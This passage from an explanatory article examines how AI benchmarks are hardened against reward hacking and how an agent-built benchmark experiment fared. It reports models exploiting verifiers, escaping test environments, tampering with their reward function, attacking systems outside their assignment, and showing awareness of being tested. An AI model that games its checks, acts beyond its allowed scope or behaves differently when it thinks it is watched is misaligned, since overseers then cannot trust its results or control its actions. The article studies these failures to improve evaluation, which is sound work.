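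This one example is direct evidence that such tasks exist, but Zhong and colleagues do not estimate how many others there are. A similar problem arises when developers test a robot in a video generated by a model. The video may show the robot succeeding where a real one would have failed, and without a real attempt there is nothing to compare it with.

### What hardening costs

Cost is a weaker explanation, at least for short tasks. Zhong and colleagues estimate they spent about $5,000 on model calls for all their hardening runs, comparisons and final tests. The main KernelBench experiments also used eight H200 graphics processors for about 48 hours. Model calls for the revised loop cost less than $2 per Terminal-Bench task, which is little compared with the hundreds of hours spent repairing SWE-bench Pro.

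Longer tasks could change this. Suppose an honest attempt and an attack each take 24 hours, and a loop runs 15 rounds with one of each per round. Hardening one task would then take 30 days, even if every attack succeeded on the first try and every patch passed. Developers can harden many tasks at once, but they still have to pay for the computing.

Benchmark builders may also have little reason to put effort into closing loopholes. A sound benchmark mostly benefits its users, and the builders may get the same credit for publishing it whether or not it is sound. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on incentives, not on evidence of how builders decide. Some have clearly made the effort, including the maintainers who adopted the loop.

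AI companies have stronger reasons to pay for sound training environments, because training on hackable ones can make a model behave worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic's month-long freeze suggests that it was limited more by its capacity for review than by unwillingness to spend.

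### When an agent builds the benchmark

If people are needed mainly to decide what a test should measure, an agent building a test alone should do worse than one with guidance. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this in an experiment called AutoBenchmark. They asked Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to build benchmarks for AI research agents. Each benchmark needed ten tasks, a reference solution and grading rules.

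In each of ten rounds, the agent wrote or revised the tasks, and the reference solution had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 on the agent's own verifier. Muse Spark and a weaker Meta model then attempted the tasks. Five AI judges, also running Muse Spark, checked whether the benchmark was valid, correct, feasible, useful and acceptable overall. Each new round started from the hardest version that had passed all five judges. Two outside models, Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, also attempted the final version, and the agent never saw their results.

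The researchers varied how much direction people gave the agent. With no direction, the agent chose its own subject. With brief direction, it got a one-sentence description of what to test. With detailed direction, it got a full specification and a selected set of sources. One subject was Rebuttal Bench, where the task is to judge whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism of a paper. The other was Graveyard Bench, where a model must propose research ideas that earlier work has not already shown to be dead ends. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

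| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | None | 98.0 | 80 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Brief | 83.1 | 81 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| Graveyard Bench | Brief | 90.7 | 75.4 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 84.4 | 52 |

Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the unaided benchmark and 65.9 on the detailed version of Rebuttal Bench. This drop is not a reliable measure of the effect of human direction, because the unaided result comes from a single run on a different subject, and the agent may just have picked an easy one. Within the same subject, going from brief to detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score by 17.2 points on Rebuttal Bench and 6.3 on Graveyard Bench. With ten tasks and one attempt at each, 6.3 points is less than one task is worth. Detailed direction also came with the sources, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the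 effect came from the instructions and how much from the sources.

A further test avoids some of these problems. On a third subject, repairing faults that quietly make AI training worse, the agent had stopped making progress after five rounds. The researchers copied the project and gave one copy three instructions: make the task several hours long, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and test the repaired program's behaviour instead of using a fixed checker. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the guided version and 83.8 on the unguided one. Both versions used the same subject, agent and sources, but each again had only one run.

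The AI judges also caught problems. They found that files meant as neutral evidence contained the answers, and that a supposed book chapter was a copy of a university's home page. They rejected one version of Rebuttal Bench as infeasible even though it was the hardest so far in that run. But the same model built and judged the benchmark, so the judges may have missed some of the same flaws the builder did.

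AutoBenchmark measures difficulty rather than resistance to exploits, so it bears on only part of the question. It suggests that people still contribute a lot by deciding what to test and how. Li and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to delegate judging which problems are worth making difficult.

### Will better models remove the need?

Li and colleagues also expect their results to change as models improve, and some evidence suggests that these limits belong to present systems. In the revised hardening project, weaker models repaired verifiers against stronger ones, and more rounds helped. Across the project's three benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, or 68%. The revised loop also rejected honest work on Terminal-Bench far less often than the first loop had, though the models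 and tasks differed between the two.

Models can already make many of the simpler judgements about whether an attempt is legitimate. In Zhong and colleagues' audit, a model judge classified 75% of 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms. The attackers had been told to cheat, which made judging easier than it would be with ordinary runs.

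Newer models may also exploit fewer of the loopholes that remain. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted two vulnerable services that were outside the assignment. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these services in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra on such traps, though it had penalised cheating on other tasks. But in a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's behaviour in tests may therefore be a less reliable guide to how it behaves in real use.

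Astra's restraint also depended on how explicitly people stated the limits. The UK AI Security Institute put it in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Progress also helps the models that search for loopholes. Anthropic says that reward hacking in training becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance. When Opus 5 could read the verifier, most of its attacks on the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks still succeeded.

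Better models should therefore help most with finding exploits and writing patches, where the evidence of improvement is strongest. They may also learn to predict what a task's owner would accept, at least when the owner's purpose is clear from the instructions. But even better models won't be able to check the secure-deletion task until its environment records whether the agent overwrote the file.
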